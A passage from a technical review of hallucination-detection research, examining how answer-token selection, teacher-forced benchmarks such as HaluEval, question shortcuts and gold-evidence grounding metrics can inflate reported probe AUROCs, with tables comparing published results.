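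| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "It is Hartford, Connecticut." | "It is New Haven, Connecticut." |
| Method | Search for "Hartford" | Extraction by a language model |
| Marked answer | Hartford | New Haven, Connecticut |
| Token that the probe reads | Hartford | Connecticut |

If the extractor often includes such trailing words, a probe can learn to treat a state name after a comma as a sign of a wrong answer. This would raise its AUROC on the test set, although the pattern has nothing to do with truth. On a live question, nobody can run step 2, so the extractor would have to handle both responses. It might mark "Hartford, Connecticut" in the correct response, and the probe would then read "Connecticut" and raise a false alarm.

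Step 4 may also make the test easier. Orgad and colleagues drop responses in which no answer was found to avoid bias, since a missing answer would itself be a sign of an error. But the search in step 2 can't fail on a response that contains the reference answer, so on open-ended questions the dropped responses are nearly all wrong. They are probably vague or evasive responses, which a deployed detector would still have to score.

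### How large the inflation could be

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the position gives away a share p of the wrong answers, so that the probe scores them as more suspect than every correct answer. If the probe has an AUROC of a on the remaining wrong answers, then

AUROC = p + (1 − p)a

For Mistral on TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC at the last token was 0.71, so a = 0.71. Leakage alone would raise this to 0.85 if p were 0.48, which means the position would have to reveal nearly half of the wrong answers. That seems like a lot for a few stray words. For Llama, whose AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.83, revealing about one wrong answer in ten would be enough.

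Four of the datasets have a short list of permitted answers, which rules can find without the key, so they allow a rough comparison with the six open-ended datasets. Reading the exact answer instead of the last token raised AUROC on these four by an average of 0.08 for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 0.11 for the instruction-tuned Llama. On the open-ended datasets, the average gains were 0.12 and 0.06. If the search for the reference answer were the main source of the improvement, the open-ended datasets should show clearly larger gains in both models, but they do so only in Mistral.

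So reading the answer token probably helps in its own right. The comparison assumes that the rules for short lists treat right and wrong answers alike, which the appendix doesn't state explicitly. The comparison also can't show how much of the gain on any one open-ended dataset is real.

### Whether finding the token requires the answer

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could extract every answer, right or wrong, and say they searched for the reference answer first for efficiency. As a proof of concept, they had each of the four models extract answers from its own responses to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with success rates of 95% to 99%.

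In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) object that locating the exact answer requires the ground truth, which they call a "chicken-and-egg problem". They add that for open-ended questions this usually also requires a second language model, which adds computing time.

Finding the exact answer token only requires identifying what the response gives as its answer, so the objection goes too far as a claim about the token's position. A reader who has never heard of Connecticut can see that "It is New Haven, Connecticut" gives New Haven as its answer. Wang and colleagues describe the exact answer token as one that matches the ground truth, but by that description a wrong response would have no such token, and Orgad and colleagues probed wrong responses too.

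The objection does hold for the published results on open-ended questions, because the procedure that produced them used the reference answer. The success rates of 95% to 99% show that extraction without the reference answer is feasible, but not that the AUROCs would stay the same. These rates also combine correct and incorrect responses.

Using the correct answer to choose which token to read may affect more than detection scores. Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick the one most likely to be correct. For some types of error on TriviaQA, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over ordinary decoding methods. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. If the program used the same search to find the answers in these samples, the token position may have helped the probe pick the correct ones.

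Nobody appears to have measured the inflation. Orgad and colleagues report no run with a single extractor, and Wang and colleagues do not test the exact answer position. Measuring the inflation would take fairly little work, since the code is public. A researcher would keep the responses, labels, layer and training split fixed, and locate every answer twice, once by the published procedure and once with the language model alone. Training and testing a probe on each set of positions would give two AUROCs for the same responses. The difference between them would be the inflation, apart from a small loss due to extraction mistakes.

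The result would be more useful if the first probe were also tested on the second set of positions, which would show how well the published probe would be likely to perform in deployment. The test should also keep responses without an extractable answer, with the probe reading their last token instead.

### One extractor for every response

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave every question and response to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to extract the short answer whether or not it was correct. One example in their prompt is a response that wrongly credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, for which the right extraction is "Thomas Edison". A manual check found that 96.62% of the extractions were accurate.

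Their probes at the last exact answer token reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.94 across six base models and four datasets. Two of the models and two of the datasets allow a loose comparison with the earlier results:

| Base model and dataset | Orgad and colleagues, two methods | Luo and colleagues, one extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.84 |
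| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The values on TriviaQA are lower than the earlier results, as expected if those results were inflated, but the values on HotpotQA are higher. Luo and colleagues also trained on only 2,000 questions per dataset, which could by itself explain the drop. The table does show that a probe at the exact answer position is useful even when that position is found without the reference answer.

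Luo and colleagues improved on these figures by adjusting how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question's key words, which GPT-4o also located. This raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.83.

Like Orgad and colleagues, they dropped responses when they couldn't extract an answer. Their extractor is also expensive for live use, and a company that sends every response to a strong second model could ask that model whether the answer is true. Having the original model extract its own answer avoids the need for a strong second model. So would using a small model trained only for extraction, which Orgad and colleagues suggest for real applications.

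### The end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues avoid extraction by reading the last token of the response's first sentence, where they observe that models often state the answer. A short program finds the end of that sentence by scanning for the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation, an ellipsis or someone's initials. They call this first-sentence truncation.

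They compared this position with the last token of the response on five question-answering datasets, using a small neural network as the probe and a layer chosen without correctness labels. Reading this position instead of the last token raised the average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 0.85 to 0.87 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were often close together. Llama tended to continue to the length limit, repeating itself or drifting off topic.

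In one example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Llama's response began with "No", continued with a statement that both were American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". The rule would select the activations at "No", although the final answer is the opposite.

The test conditions suited the rule because Wang and colleagues prompted for answers as brief as possible and capped them at 30 tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering would often not give its answer in the first sentence. They also didn't compare the rule directly with using exact answer tokens, so it is unclear how much accuracy the simpler rule loses.

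### Answers in a fixed format

A developer can also make the model put its answer in a known place. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) told models to return only an actor's name for the film-cast questions of Orgad and colleagues. For mathematics, the models wrote brief reasoning and then a line with the final number. Lu removed any closing full stop and end marker and read the last remaining token, which is part of the answer whether the answer is right or wrong.

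Forcing short answers has the drawback of changing the kind of response users get. Orgad and colleagues avoided it because they wanted to imitate ordinary use. The change is less of a problem for applications that need only a name or a number.

Lu's results also show that choosing the token fairly doesn't establish what a probe has learned. After each answer, the same model had to say whether it believed the answer was correct, and Lu looked at cases where this judgement was wrong. Lu fitted a simple probe, built from the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers, on films and tested it on mathematics, and vice versa. In all eight tests, across four models, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected. The probability of this ordering ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, whereas an ideal correctness probe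 would score 0.

The probe may therefore have tracked whether the model judged its answer correct more than whether the answer was correct. The test covered only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly across eight attempts, and on which it gave confident judgements, so it doesn't show how often this would mislead a detector in ordinary use.

### Scoring every token

Methods that read one token per response are a poor fit for long responses that make many claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe that scores every token as the model writes it. Annotators mark names, dates and other entities in the training texts as correct or hallucinated. Part of the training objective uses only the highest score within each marked entity, because the error may lie in a single token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002".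 This trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in each hallucinated entity and a low score to every token in a correct one. The trained probe can run on a new response without anyone locating an answer first.

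## Benchmarks that put the reference answer in the model's input

Researchers need both right and wrong answers to train and test a detector. Collecting a model's own mistakes is slow because someone has to check every response. Many benchmarks avoid this work by supplying answers that are already labeled. The correct answer comes from an existing dataset, and a language model generates a false one. The benchmark then feeds each answer to the model under test as if that model had generated it, a technique called teacher forcing. Because the correct and false answers come from different sources, a probe can learn to distinguish the sources.

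### How a teacher-forced test is built

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, produced 10,000 pairs of correct and false answers in three steps:

1. They took questions from HotpotQA, an existing question-answering dataset, with the correct answer and a relevant passage for each.
2. ChatGPT received all three and wrote a false answer that sounded plausible. The instructions described four ways to go wrong, such as misunderstanding the question or contradicting the passage, and allowed only about five words more than the correct answer.
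3. ChatGPT wrote another false answer under a different style of instruction, then picked the more plausible of the two.

Li and colleagues used the pairs to test whether chat models recognise hallucinations. ChatGPT classified 62.59% of the answers correctly. Researchers who study a model's internals use the same pairs to train and test probes. They add one of the two answers to the question, run the model on the whole text and record the activations at the answer's tokens. They train a probe on some of these recordings and test it on the rest.

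HaluEval includes a question about the political party of the man who officially opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The table shows the dataset's two answers beside one that a model might write itself.

| | Teacher-forced, correct | Teacher-forced, false | Live generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Conservative" | "Labour Party" | "The man who opened it in 1972 belonged to the Conservative Party." |
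| Author | HotpotQA's annotators | ChatGPT, working from the correct answer | The model under test |
| Source of the label | Correct by construction | False by construction | A grader compares the answer with the reference afterwards |

A probe's input activations depend on every word the model has processed so far, so they carry information about the answer's length, vocabulary and style as well as any information the model has about whether the answer is true. Training gives weight to whatever separates the two labels, and in HaluEval length separates them very well. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report that the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so ChatGPT often wrote far more than the five extra words it was allowed.

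A probe that learned to treat long answers as false would get a high AUROC on HaluEval. On a live question, it would probably flag the correct 12-word answer in the table as false.

### What the wording alone gives away

Namjoo and colleagues measured this effect with a classifier that has no access to the question or to any model's activations. It uses six numbers from the answer's text:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
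- how many negation words it contains
- the rate of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the share of words that are distinct

They trained a logistic regression on these features, keeping both answers to each question on the same side of the train-test split.

| Benchmark | AUROC from six features | What the classifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions and answers) | 0.973 | Mostly length. Without the last three features, the AUROC is 0.544. |
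| MedHallu | 0.821 | Partly length. Word count alone gives 0.710. |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | Mostly negation. Without the first two features, the AUROC is 0.592. |

The result for MedHallu is notable because its creators took precautions. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired the conclusions of medical papers with false answers written by Qwen2.5-14B, an open model whose input included the correct answer and its source. They limited each false answer to within 10% of the correct one's length, and normally kept it only if at least one of three other language models picked it over the correct one. The length limit should have made word count a poor guide to which answers were false, so it may not have held in practice. The check with other models doesn't solve the problem either, because it tests whether a single false answer is convincing, while a classifier can learn habits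 that thousands of false answers share.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of its correct answers and in none of the false ones, partly because often nothing happens when someone defies a superstition. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation can be appropriate here, but a detector that learned to classify negative answers as correct would be of little use on ordinary questions.

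### Teacher-forced and live results compared

If differences in wording produce a detector's high AUROC, the AUROC should fall when the model writes its own answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu test this with DRIFT, a probe they designed. They record activations at four layers, 60% to 85% of the way through the model, and average each layer's activations over the answer's tokens. For each of the six pairs of layers, they compute the difference between the two averages, the distance between them and their cosine similarity. A logistic regression uses these numbers (49,164 for Llama-3.3-70B) to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

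DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers. When the model wrote its own responses, the AUROC was 0.62.

The comparison is part of a larger study of 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets. Only Llama-3.3-70B went through all 22 methods. The other 11 models ran a handful of methods on two of the datasets. As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu computed a score from the text alone:

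s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Here tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight, and the cosine measures how similar two such lists are. The table shows this control beside DRIFT and SAPLMA, an older probe that reads the last token at one layer. All figures are for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Dataset | Format according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
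|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Teacher-forced | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | Teacher-forced | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Teacher-forced | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Legal questions | Teacher-forced | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth | Live | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HaluBench | Live | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build benchmarks. The evidence for this is good on HaluEval, where the text control and the six surface features agree almost exactly even though different researchers computed them differently.

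However, teacher forcing does not raise every detector's score. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.58. Some of these methods measure how much a model's answers vary or how confident it is, which may have little to do with the length of a prewritten text. On the legal questions, the text control reached 0.89 while both probes stayed near chance. Revealing wording in a benchmark can raise a detector's score, so researchers have to check each detector for this effect.

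### Weaknesses in the PARALLAX results

The text control is oracle-dependent, since its formula includes the reference answer. It also produces only one number per pair, so the formula doesn't show how the correct and false answers get different scores. The reported AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA doesn't fit a control that compares each answer with the reference, because every correct answer would then match perfectly and the AUROC would be close to 1 on any dataset whose false answers use different words. The six-feature classifier is better evidence of leakage because it scores each answer by itself.

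Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA put the correct and false answers together in one prompt, and their diagram labels both. In HaluEval's standard test, the prompt contains only one of the two, chosen at random. Li and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT the correct answer for comparison, but its accuracy dropped to 49.19%. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's formula for extracting activations has a single response after the prompt, which matches the standard test better than their description does. They also say GPT-4 wrote MedHallu's false answers, but the benchmark they cite is a different one with a similar name.

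HaluBench matters more because it provides the study's main evidence that some probes work. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its answers as freely generated. But Namjoo and colleagues report that 10,000 of its 14,900 test items come word for word from HaluEval, with the same labels, and that the six surface features reach 0.971 on those items. HaluBench's creators made other false answers by altering correct ones.

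DRIFT's 0.91 on this dataset may therefore come from the same differences in wording as its 0.96 on HaluEval. The text control's 0.77 on HaluBench supports this, although the control scores near 0.50 on live data in the diagram. SAPLMA's results are also hard to reconcile. As a trained probe, it should have been able to detect a difference in length, yet it scored 0.54 on HaluEval and 0.91 on a dataset made largely from HaluEval.

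RAGTruth contains natural errors that models made while answering from documents, which human annotators then marked. The dataset is older than Llama-3.3-70B, so other models must have written the annotated responses, and Llama read them as prewritten text. This is still teacher forcing, but the same models wrote both the accurate and the hallucinated responses, which removes the most obvious difference between the two groups.

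The study's text describes RAGTruth as unsolved, with every method scoring between 0.43 and 0.57, but its main table shows scores from 0.39 to 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled responses. If that score is right, at least one method detects errors in RAGTruth. TPA, an attribution method by Lu and colleagues, also did much better on RAGTruth, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.91 on other models.

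Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report three different results for DRIFT when it is trained and tested on HaluEval: 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in a table of statistical checks and 0.64 in a table about transfer between datasets. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT scores only 0.04 above the text control. Their rule treats any lead below 0.05 as a sign of leakage, but they count this result as genuine.

The drop in AUROC from 0.96 to 0.62 remains the most relevant finding, but wording may not account for all of it. One test uses text that ChatGPT generated to be false, while the other uses a model's own mistakes, which the model may represent as true and which could therefore be harder to detect. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also don't explain how they labelled the live responses, and labelling mistakes would lower the AUROC further. The 0.34 drop is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the inflation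 in this experiment.

They say in their introduction and conclusion that teacher forcing inflates AUROC by a larger amount, up to 0.43. The only difference of that size in their tables is between two detectors on MedHallu, where a combination of four methods scored 0.98 and DRIFT scored 0.55. Both detectors read prewritten answers, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of teacher forcing.

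### Testing a probe with the answer alone

Surface features can show that a benchmark leaks, but a probe may pick up subtler patterns than word counts. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, a 2026 ICML paper, Magata and Shimomura directly test probes that are supposed to detect whether an answer is grounded in retrieved documents. The model processes each prewritten answer under three conditions: by itself, after the question, and after both the question and the documents. Nobody can tell whether an answer agrees with a document without seeing the document, so a probe that does nearly as well on the answer alone has mostly learned something other than grounding.

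Magata and Shimomura report their results as AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. Reducing the detector's cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision.

In the earlier AUROC example, the two hallucinated answers had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the two correct ones had scores of 0.6 and 0.1. A cut-off just below 0.9 flags only one answer, which is hallucinated, so precision is 1. A cut-off just below 0.4 also catches the other hallucination, but it flags three answers in total, so precision is 0.67. A common way to calculate AUPRC is to average the precision at each hallucination found, which gives 0.83 here. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of about the share of hallucinated answers in the data, so the baseline depends on the dataset and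 isn't always 0.5.

On PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents, a probe that tracks how activations change through the model had an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full input. The answer alone supplied 80.6% of the signal above the baseline:

(AUPRC with the answer alone − baseline) / (AUPRC with the full input − baseline) = 0.806

If half the answers were hallucinated, for example, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer alone would reach about 0.88. Adding the question and the documents would raise this by only 0.09. Magata and Shimomura call this a mixed case because the remaining gap is small but real.

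They also built a difficult set, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote false answers after seeing the question, the documents and the correct answer. On this set, the answer alone did almost as well as the full input. The effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the true and the false answers, and adding the question improved results modestly but consistently. The surface features show the same contrast between TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

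Two controls check for errors in the experiment. One shuffles the labels, so a probe can do well only if information leaks through the procedure. The other, "hash-answer", appears from its name to replace the answers with meaningless codes. The results indicate that the signal comes from the natural wording of the answers rather than a simple fault in the pipeline.

A high answer-only score doesn't prove that a probe has learned only style. A model might recognise "aspirin works by blocking calcium channels" as false without seeing any question, and a probe that relied on this would be detecting factual errors, though still not grounding. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, makes a similar distinction. In one of its examples, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only these options might pick the can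 because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some understanding. *BenchMarker* therefore reports a shortcut only if models choose the right option without the question and also fail to reconstruct the question.

### Removing the most revealing pairs

Some benchmarks can be repaired. Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-Prune, which removes the pairs of answers that do most to give the labels away. They first fit their six-feature classifier to the whole benchmark. Each pair then gets a score:

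b = Σ |β| · |Δ|

For each feature, β is the classifier's weight and Δ is the difference between the correct and the false answer, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole.

Suppose correct answers tend to contain more negation and more words, and the classifier's weights for these features are 1.0 and 0.2. In one pair, the correct answer is two standard deviations higher than the false one on negation, but it is shorter. The pair scores 1.0 × 2 = 2 for negation and 0 for length, because its difference in length goes against the trend.

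The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC falls to a chosen limit. It then tries putting removed pairs back and keeps any that don't push the AUROC over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, the procedure kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and reduced the six-feature AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. The smaller set ranked 14 language models in much the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The average correlation for random subsets of the same size was 0.961.

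Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether the cleaning changes what classifiers learn. They used nine existing models to turn each answer into internal activations or a similar representation, then trained a logistic regression on these, much like training a probe. For the test, they had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the surface features suggest the wrong answer. The false answers open with a negation, hedge and run long, while the correct ones are short, plain statements.

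With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA picked the correct answer in 27% of these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. After training on the cleaned set, it picked the correct answer in 45%. Accuracy rose for eight of the nine models, and five of these gains were statistically significant. On 131 other pairs, whose style had not been deliberately manipulated, the cleaning did not significantly change any model's accuracy.

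This is direct evidence that probes trained on prewritten answers can learn style instead of truth. The repair also has limits, since the Llama classifier still did slightly worse than chance on the reversed pairs. Namjoo and colleagues warn that a low score on six features doesn't prove a benchmark is free of leakage. Pruning also can't turn prewritten errors into the kind a model makes itself.

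### Shortcuts in the question

Letting the model write its own answers removes the difference in authorship, but the questions can still mislead. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied probes that predict, just before a model answers, whether it will be right. They describe three kinds of shortcut:

- **Subject.** If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can predict errors by recognising history questions.
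- **Question type.** A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost always wrong.
- **Incomplete answer keys.** A dataset may list only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics. Correct answers outside the list count as errors, and they may be concentrated in certain subjects.

These shortcuts can make a probe appear to detect what the model knows when the probe has learned only which questions in that dataset the model tends to get wrong. The shortcuts do not reveal the correct answer, and a detector in live use also has access to the question.

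Seo and colleagues use the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) to measure the problem. They give each question to sBERT, a small language model with 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. The classifier receives no information from inside Llama, and sBERT is too small to store many facts. The classifier's AUROC is the AQE. Subtracting it from the AUROC of a probe on Llama's activations gives an estimate of how much those activations improve the prediction.

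The AQE was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, well above chance. Seo and colleagues then reduced the shortcuts in four of these datasets. They removed two-option questions from HotpotQA, tested on unfamiliar subjects in ParaRel and Explain, and did both in Mintaka.

| Dataset | AQE, original | AQE, fewer shortcuts | Probe, original | Probe, fewer shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
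| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, the probe had a high AUROC of 0.89, but access to Llama's activations added only 0.06 to the 0.83 obtained from the question alone. With fewer shortcuts, the probe's AUROC was much lower, but its lead over the question-only score grew to 0.13. On Explain, which has long answers, the lead instead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

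These differences are approximate because AUROCs aren't additive, and the information a probe uses about the question may overlap with what it learns about the model. Testing on new subjects also makes the task harder for reasons other than shortcuts. Knowing that a question is difficult is useful in practice as long as users ask the same mix of questions as the benchmark, but the benefit may disappear when that mix changes.

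Question shortcuts and answer shortcuts tend to affect different kinds of test. In a complete set of HaluEval pairs, every question occurs once with a correct answer and once with a false one, so the answer's wording can predict the label but the question alone can't. In live generation, each question usually has a single answer, so the question is more likely to predict the label and the wording is less likely to. Researchers can reduce both problems by sampling several answers to each question from the same model and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones, as Lu did in the study of self-judgement, but this leaves out every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

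## Grounding metrics that need to know the relevant evidence

A system that answers from retrieved documents usually gives the model several passages, and often only some of them contain the answer. Gold evidence labels identify those passages, so researchers can measure whether the search found them and whether the model used them.

### Five metrics and what they are for

| Metric | Formula | Ground truth it needs |
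|---|---|---|
| Context recall | Claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims in the reference answer | The reference answer |
| Attention mass on the gold passage | Sum of the attention weights on the gold passage, averaged over the answer's tokens | The gold passage |
| Retrieval-head score | Tokens of a planted fact that a head copies ÷ all tokens of that fact, averaged over tests | The planted fact's position |
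| Overlap with human rationales | Tokens that both the method and the annotator marked ÷ tokens that either marked | The annotator's marks |
| Pointing game | Hits ÷ (hits + misses) | The object's name and outline |

Context recall measures how much of the relevant evidence a search retrieved. Ragas, a software library for evaluating retrieval systems, calculates it by breaking the reference answer into claims and checking each against the retrieved text. If the text supports three of four claims, recall is 0.75. *Context Recall*, a page of the library's documentation, states that the calculation always requires a reference, because counting what a search missed requires knowing what it should have found. An older edition of the page also points to context utilization, a version of the metric that needs no reference.

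Attention mass can be used to analyze a model or to detect hallucinations. An attention head assigns weights that sum to one across the tokens processed so far, and the metric adds up the weights on the gold passage. This is a valid way to study how a model processes a test set, but a detector that treats a low value as a warning of hallucination is oracle-dependent because it needs to be given the gold passage.

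Retrieval-head scores come from tests in which researchers hide a short fact, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and ask the model about it. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head gets credit for a needle token if it attends most strongly to that token as the model writes the same token. A head that copies six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the score to explain how models find facts in long inputs, not as a detector. Once researchers have found the heads, they can read the heads' attention on a live question without planting a needle. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that the score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason, and that heads found by copying transfer poorly to other domains.

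A human rationale is the set of words that an annotator marks as the reason for a label. *ERASER* (2019) scores methods that extract rationales by how much their words overlap with the annotator's. If the annotator marks 10 tokens, the method marks 8 and they share 6, the overlap is 6 of the 12 tokens marked by either, or 0.5. *ERASER* also uses F1, which combines precision and recall (0.67 in this example), and AUPRC for methods that give every token a score. Most of its human rationales are sufficient to justify the label but may leave out other evidence that would also justify it, so a model that relied on other valid evidence would get a low score.

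The pointing game does the same for images. An attribution method produces a map for an object in the picture and scores a hit if the map's highest point lies inside the object (*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, 2019). *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the game and uses ground truth twice, first taking the object to look for from the true label and then checking for a hit against the object's annotated outline. The purpose is again evaluation. By design, the score does not depend on whether the classifier recognised the object, so a high score is little evidence that the classifier's prediction was right.

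Newer metrics score the answer and the evidence together. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), a model has to answer a question and cite the lines it used. For "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", it gets credit only if it answers "Stuart" and cites line 1,284, where Stuart says he is vegan. The paper uses this metric to separate failures of search from failures of reading.

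Gold evidence can also enter before scoring begins, where readers are more likely to miss it. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) split each question into smaller questions, called facets, and check whether the retrieved text supports the model's answer to each one. For 1,500 medical questions, GPT-4o mini wrote the facets from the question alone, which could also be done for a live question. For 3,000 HotpotQA questions, Elchafei and colleagues turned the dataset's gold supporting sentences into facets, so the procedure they published for that dataset can't be used at deployment, where those sentences are unavailable. The HotpotQA facets also guide the search, so retrieval may look better than it would in use.

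### Attention to the right passage and to any passage

Suppose a search for the Scottish question returns three passages: one stating that William Wallace became guardian in 1297, a distractor about Robert the Bruce, and a description of a later battle. For simplicity, assume that all attention goes to these passages and none to the question. The table compares a wrong answer with a right one.

| Model's answer | Wallace passage (gold) | Bruce passage | Third passage | Attention to gold | Attention to any retrieved text |
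|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robert the Bruce" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "William Wallace" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the gold-evidence metric flags the wrong answer and passes the right one. A deployable metric that sums attention to any retrieved text passes both. The AUROC on these two answers is 1 for the gold-evidence metric and 0.5 for the deployable one.

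Both rows contain the same three weights in a different order, so every measure of how concentrated the attention is gives the same result for both. The largest weight, for example, is 0.7 in each. Telling the rows apart requires knowing which passage is gold. A deployable metric has to get that information from another source, such as the content of the passages.

The gold-evidence metric can also raise false alarms. If the third passage also named Wallace but the annotators had not marked it as evidence, the metric would flag a model that took the right answer from that passage.

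Attention to retrieved text can still help detect another kind of error, in which the model ignores the documents altogether. *AggTruth* (2025) builds features for a detector from the attention that newly generated tokens give to the supplied passage as a whole. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses the model's attention weights to calculate a groundedness score for each sentence of a clinical summary. The score worked better for HuatuoGPT, a model trained on medical data, than for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, only the highest attention weight in a sentence did meaningfully better than chance. The paper suggests that this is because a general-purpose model spreads its attention widely even when its sentence is well supported.

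### Finding the faulty step in an agent's work

Research on AI agents has directly measured how much the reference answer helps. When a team of agents fails at a long task, developers want to know which step caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total finding these steps in the logs of failed runs. The resulting benchmark, Who&When, covers teams assembled by an algorithm and one team designed by hand.

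Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step, with and without the task's correct answer. They tried showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half contained the error. The table gives the percentage of runs in which GPT-4o named the right step.

| Method | Algorithm-generated, with answer | Algorithm-generated, without | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, without |
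|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 12.50 | 13.53 | 5.26 | 3.51 |
| Step by step | 25.51 | 15.31 | 7.02 | 8.77 |
| Binary search | 23.98 | 16.59 | 6.90 | 6.90 |

Having the answer helped with naming the responsible agent in every comparison, but with naming the step in only three of six, although the paper says it helped in all cases. The largest effect was on the step-by-step method, which lost 10 percentage points on the algorithm-generated runs when it didn't have the answer.

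The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, are averages over the settings with and without the answer. In the setting without it, the same two methods average 52.3% and 12.0%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*AgenTracer*, 2025) trained AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, for this task. To make training data, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct solution and had it propose a correction at each step of a failed run until a correction led to success. They also inserted errors into successful runs. AgenTracer-8B can run with or without the answer.

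*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares the published results with a rule that always picks the same step, regardless of the run's content. On the 126 algorithm-generated runs, the best such rule picks the first step.

| Method | Share of decisive steps found | Lead over the rule (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B with the answer | 0.429 | 0.270 (0.16 to 0.37) |
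| AgenTracer-8B without the answer | 0.373 | 0.214 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Always name the first step | 0.159 | – |

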